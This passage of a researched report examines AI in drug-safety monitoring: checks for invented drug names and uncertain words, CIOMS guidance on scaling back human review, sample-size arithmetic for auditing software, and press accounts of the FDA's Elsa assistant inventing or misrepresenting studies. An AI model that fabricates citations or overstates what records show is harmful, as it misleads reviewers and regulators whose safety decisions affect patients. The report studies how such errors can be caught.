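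The third check highlights words the model was uncertain about. A language model assigns a probability *p* to each possible next word, and the check calculates the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

An even choice between two words scores 1, while a 99% to 1% split scores about 0.08. Reviewers can then focus on the high-scoring words.

The name check caught every invented drug name in a random sample of 20 cases, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if all 20 cases had contained an invented name, a check that misses 14% of them would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. The check missed some misspelled names when the correct spelling also appeared in the text. It also could not detect a summary that blamed the wrong one of two drugs the patient was taking, since both names would appear in both texts. When the researchers applied it to side-effect terms, it found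 many mismatches even in human translations, so reviewers could soon ignore its warnings.

A more serious problem was that clinically accurate summaries tended to get higher scores on the uncertainty check than inaccurate ones, possibly because the model was overconfident when it was wrong. A reviewer who read only the highlighted words could therefore miss some of the worst mistakes.

Drug-safety experts also assessed the model's summaries of 210 cases and judged only 35% clinically accurate. About 60% had a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information, and 16% had a wrong dose. The paper gives both 66% and 71% for the share with a wrong or missing side effect or outcome. Bilingual reviewers judged only 60% of the existing human translations of the same cases correct, and the model had learned from similar translations.

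The model was small and is now old, so its error rates are a poor guide to what language models can do in 2026. Whichever model a company uses, the name check can stop a particular error, but a summary that passes may still have the wrong dose, date or outcome.

### Tools in use and on trial

Most of the tools that CIOMS lists as in routine use are narrower than a language model. They include duplicate detection at the FDA, automatic sorting of reports at Sweden's medicines agency, and drug-name coding in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. Much of the other research has not gone beyond experiments or pilots. Drug companies may use more AI than this suggests, because they often buy it from software suppliers that publish little about it.

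Companies have started trying language models on routine office work. Benaïche (2025) tested a ChatGPT-based tool that drafts follow-up letters, such as one asking a doctor for a patient's medical history. Staff needed only two hours of training, and Benaïche reports that the tool improved efficiency. The task suits a language model because an employee can read the letter before sending it.

*Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, by Glaser, Raghu and colleagues, describes using language models to help GSK staff find side effects in scientific articles, a task the staff still do mostly by hand. Mistakes are harder to catch here because nobody sees the articles that the software wrongly sets aside. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports*, Abate, Poncato and colleagues (2025) tried ChatGPT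 and Gemini on the medical reviewer's job of judging whether COVID-19 vaccines had caused heart inflammation.

*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, suggests that language models are closer to practical use for narrow tasks with checkable answers than for fully autonomous judgement. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of drug-related liver injury, warns that a model can cite real records but overstate what they prove, or treat a lack of evidence as a sign that a drug is safe. A reviewer who only confirms that the records exist would miss both mistakes.

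### When a sample may replace full review

CIOMS published its recommendations in December 2025. This non-binding guidance ties the amount of human oversight to the harm an unnoticed mistake could do. Besides people in or on the loop, it describes someone "in command", who can decide whether and when to use the system. An organisation that wants to run any step without human oversight should justify this with a risk assessment and have other protections in place.

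A person on the loop can have less control here than on a ship. A reviewer who checks a sample of last week's reports can correct those cases and have the software improved, but any error may already have affected a decision.

CIOMS recommends that people review a high proportion of cases at first. They may later check fewer cases, or check them less often or in less depth, if the software has met performance targets the organisation set in advance and experts have examined samples of its output. If performance drops, they should return to full review at least until the software meets its targets again. For example, if the software misses serious cases, staff could review everything it classed as non-serious until they understand the problem. After an update, reviewers should concentrate on the cases it affects.

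This is sensible, but it lets each organisation choose its own targets, and a company that wants to save money has a reason to set easy ones. An outside inspector should ask for the targets and the date the company set them.

Better software also makes reviewers less reliable. CIOMS says that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than common ones, and suggests planting false outputs in a training system to counter automation bias. It also expects automation to leave organisations with fewer and less experienced safety specialists. The people who check the samples may eventually have processed few reports themselves, a problem Bainbridge warned about with plant operators.

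### How many cases to check

A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one error must check enough cases that the chance of finding none is 5% or less. If 1% of cases are wrong, each randomly chosen case has a 99% chance of being right, so the number of cases *n* must satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The reviewer therefore needs 299 cases. The number rises quickly as errors become rarer:

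| Share of cases that are wrong | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of including an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who notices only 80% of them would need 373 cases instead of 299.

Checking a random sample of all reports is a poor way to find errors that are rare but grave. Suppose a company processes 100,000 reports a year, 500 of them describe a death, and the software marks ten of those 500 as non-serious. Only 0.01% of all reports have this error, so a random sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including one. But the error affects 2% of the reports of deaths, so a reviewer who checked 149 of those at random would have at least a 95% chance of finding one.

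The reviewer must find those reports without relying on the software's own labels, for example by searching the text for words such as "died". Maintainers could also test the software after every update on old reports with confirmed outcomes. These should resemble current reports, or the software may do better in the test than in daily use.

Even a good test only estimates how often the software fails. If missing a single death is unacceptable, the company needs a rule that sends every report containing words that suggest a death to a person, whatever the software has decided. The rule will produce false alarms and miss unusual wording, but it doesn't depend on the software's judgement. The same approach is useful for new side effects, where the first sign may be three or four reports and missing one could delay a warning.

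### Elsa, the FDA's assistant

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for its staff. Its intended uses included summarising side-effect reports. The FDA described the pilot as very successful, but two days after the launch Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that some employees found Elsa accurate and helpful while others said it could give wrong answers.

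In a CNN report published on 23 July, three FDA employees said that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones (Engadget, *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*). One source said that anything Elsa produced was unreliable if staff had no time to double-check it. NBC Palm Springs (2025), carrying CNN's report, added that Elsa could not open many of the documents reviewers need to judge whether a product is safe and effective.

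An FDA spokesman replied that CNN had "mischaracterized" the information the agency gave it, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. The commissioner, Marty Makary, said he had not heard those specific concerns and staff did not have to use Elsa. NOTUS's *They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software* reports that he also told CNN most staff used it for organising work, such as finding studies and summarising meetings. This is only partly reassuring, because an invented study could mislead someone who uses Elsa to find research.

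Makary accepted that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate", like other language models. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, admitted that it could invent studies, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *News items* (2025). A month earlier, officials had said they had taken critical steps to ensure that it did not hallucinate, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate*.

The press reports establish that Elsa could invent studies, but not how often it did. They rely largely on accounts from a few unnamed employees at an agency with thousands of staff, and they don't show that an invented study influenced a decision about any drug.

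Another employee raised a concern that may matter more. The employee told CNN that if Elsa reduces 20 pages of research to one paragraph, nobody can know whether it has left out something a human reviewer would have considered important. A reviewer can discover an invented study by trying to look it up, but has to read all 20 pages to discover an omission, and the summary was supposed to save that work.

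The FDA has since released newer versions of Elsa, and its leadership has changed. The agency's draft framework for AI models covers evidence about drugs, not tools that help its staff work faster. The FDA does not appear to have published an error rate for any version of Elsa, so outsiders cannot tell whether the newer ones cite fewer nonexistent studies. Its staff could get a first estimate with little work by looking up 299 randomly chosen references from Elsa's answers. Measuring omissions would take longer, because experts would have to read a sample of the original documents and list the important findings before seeing Elsa's summaries.
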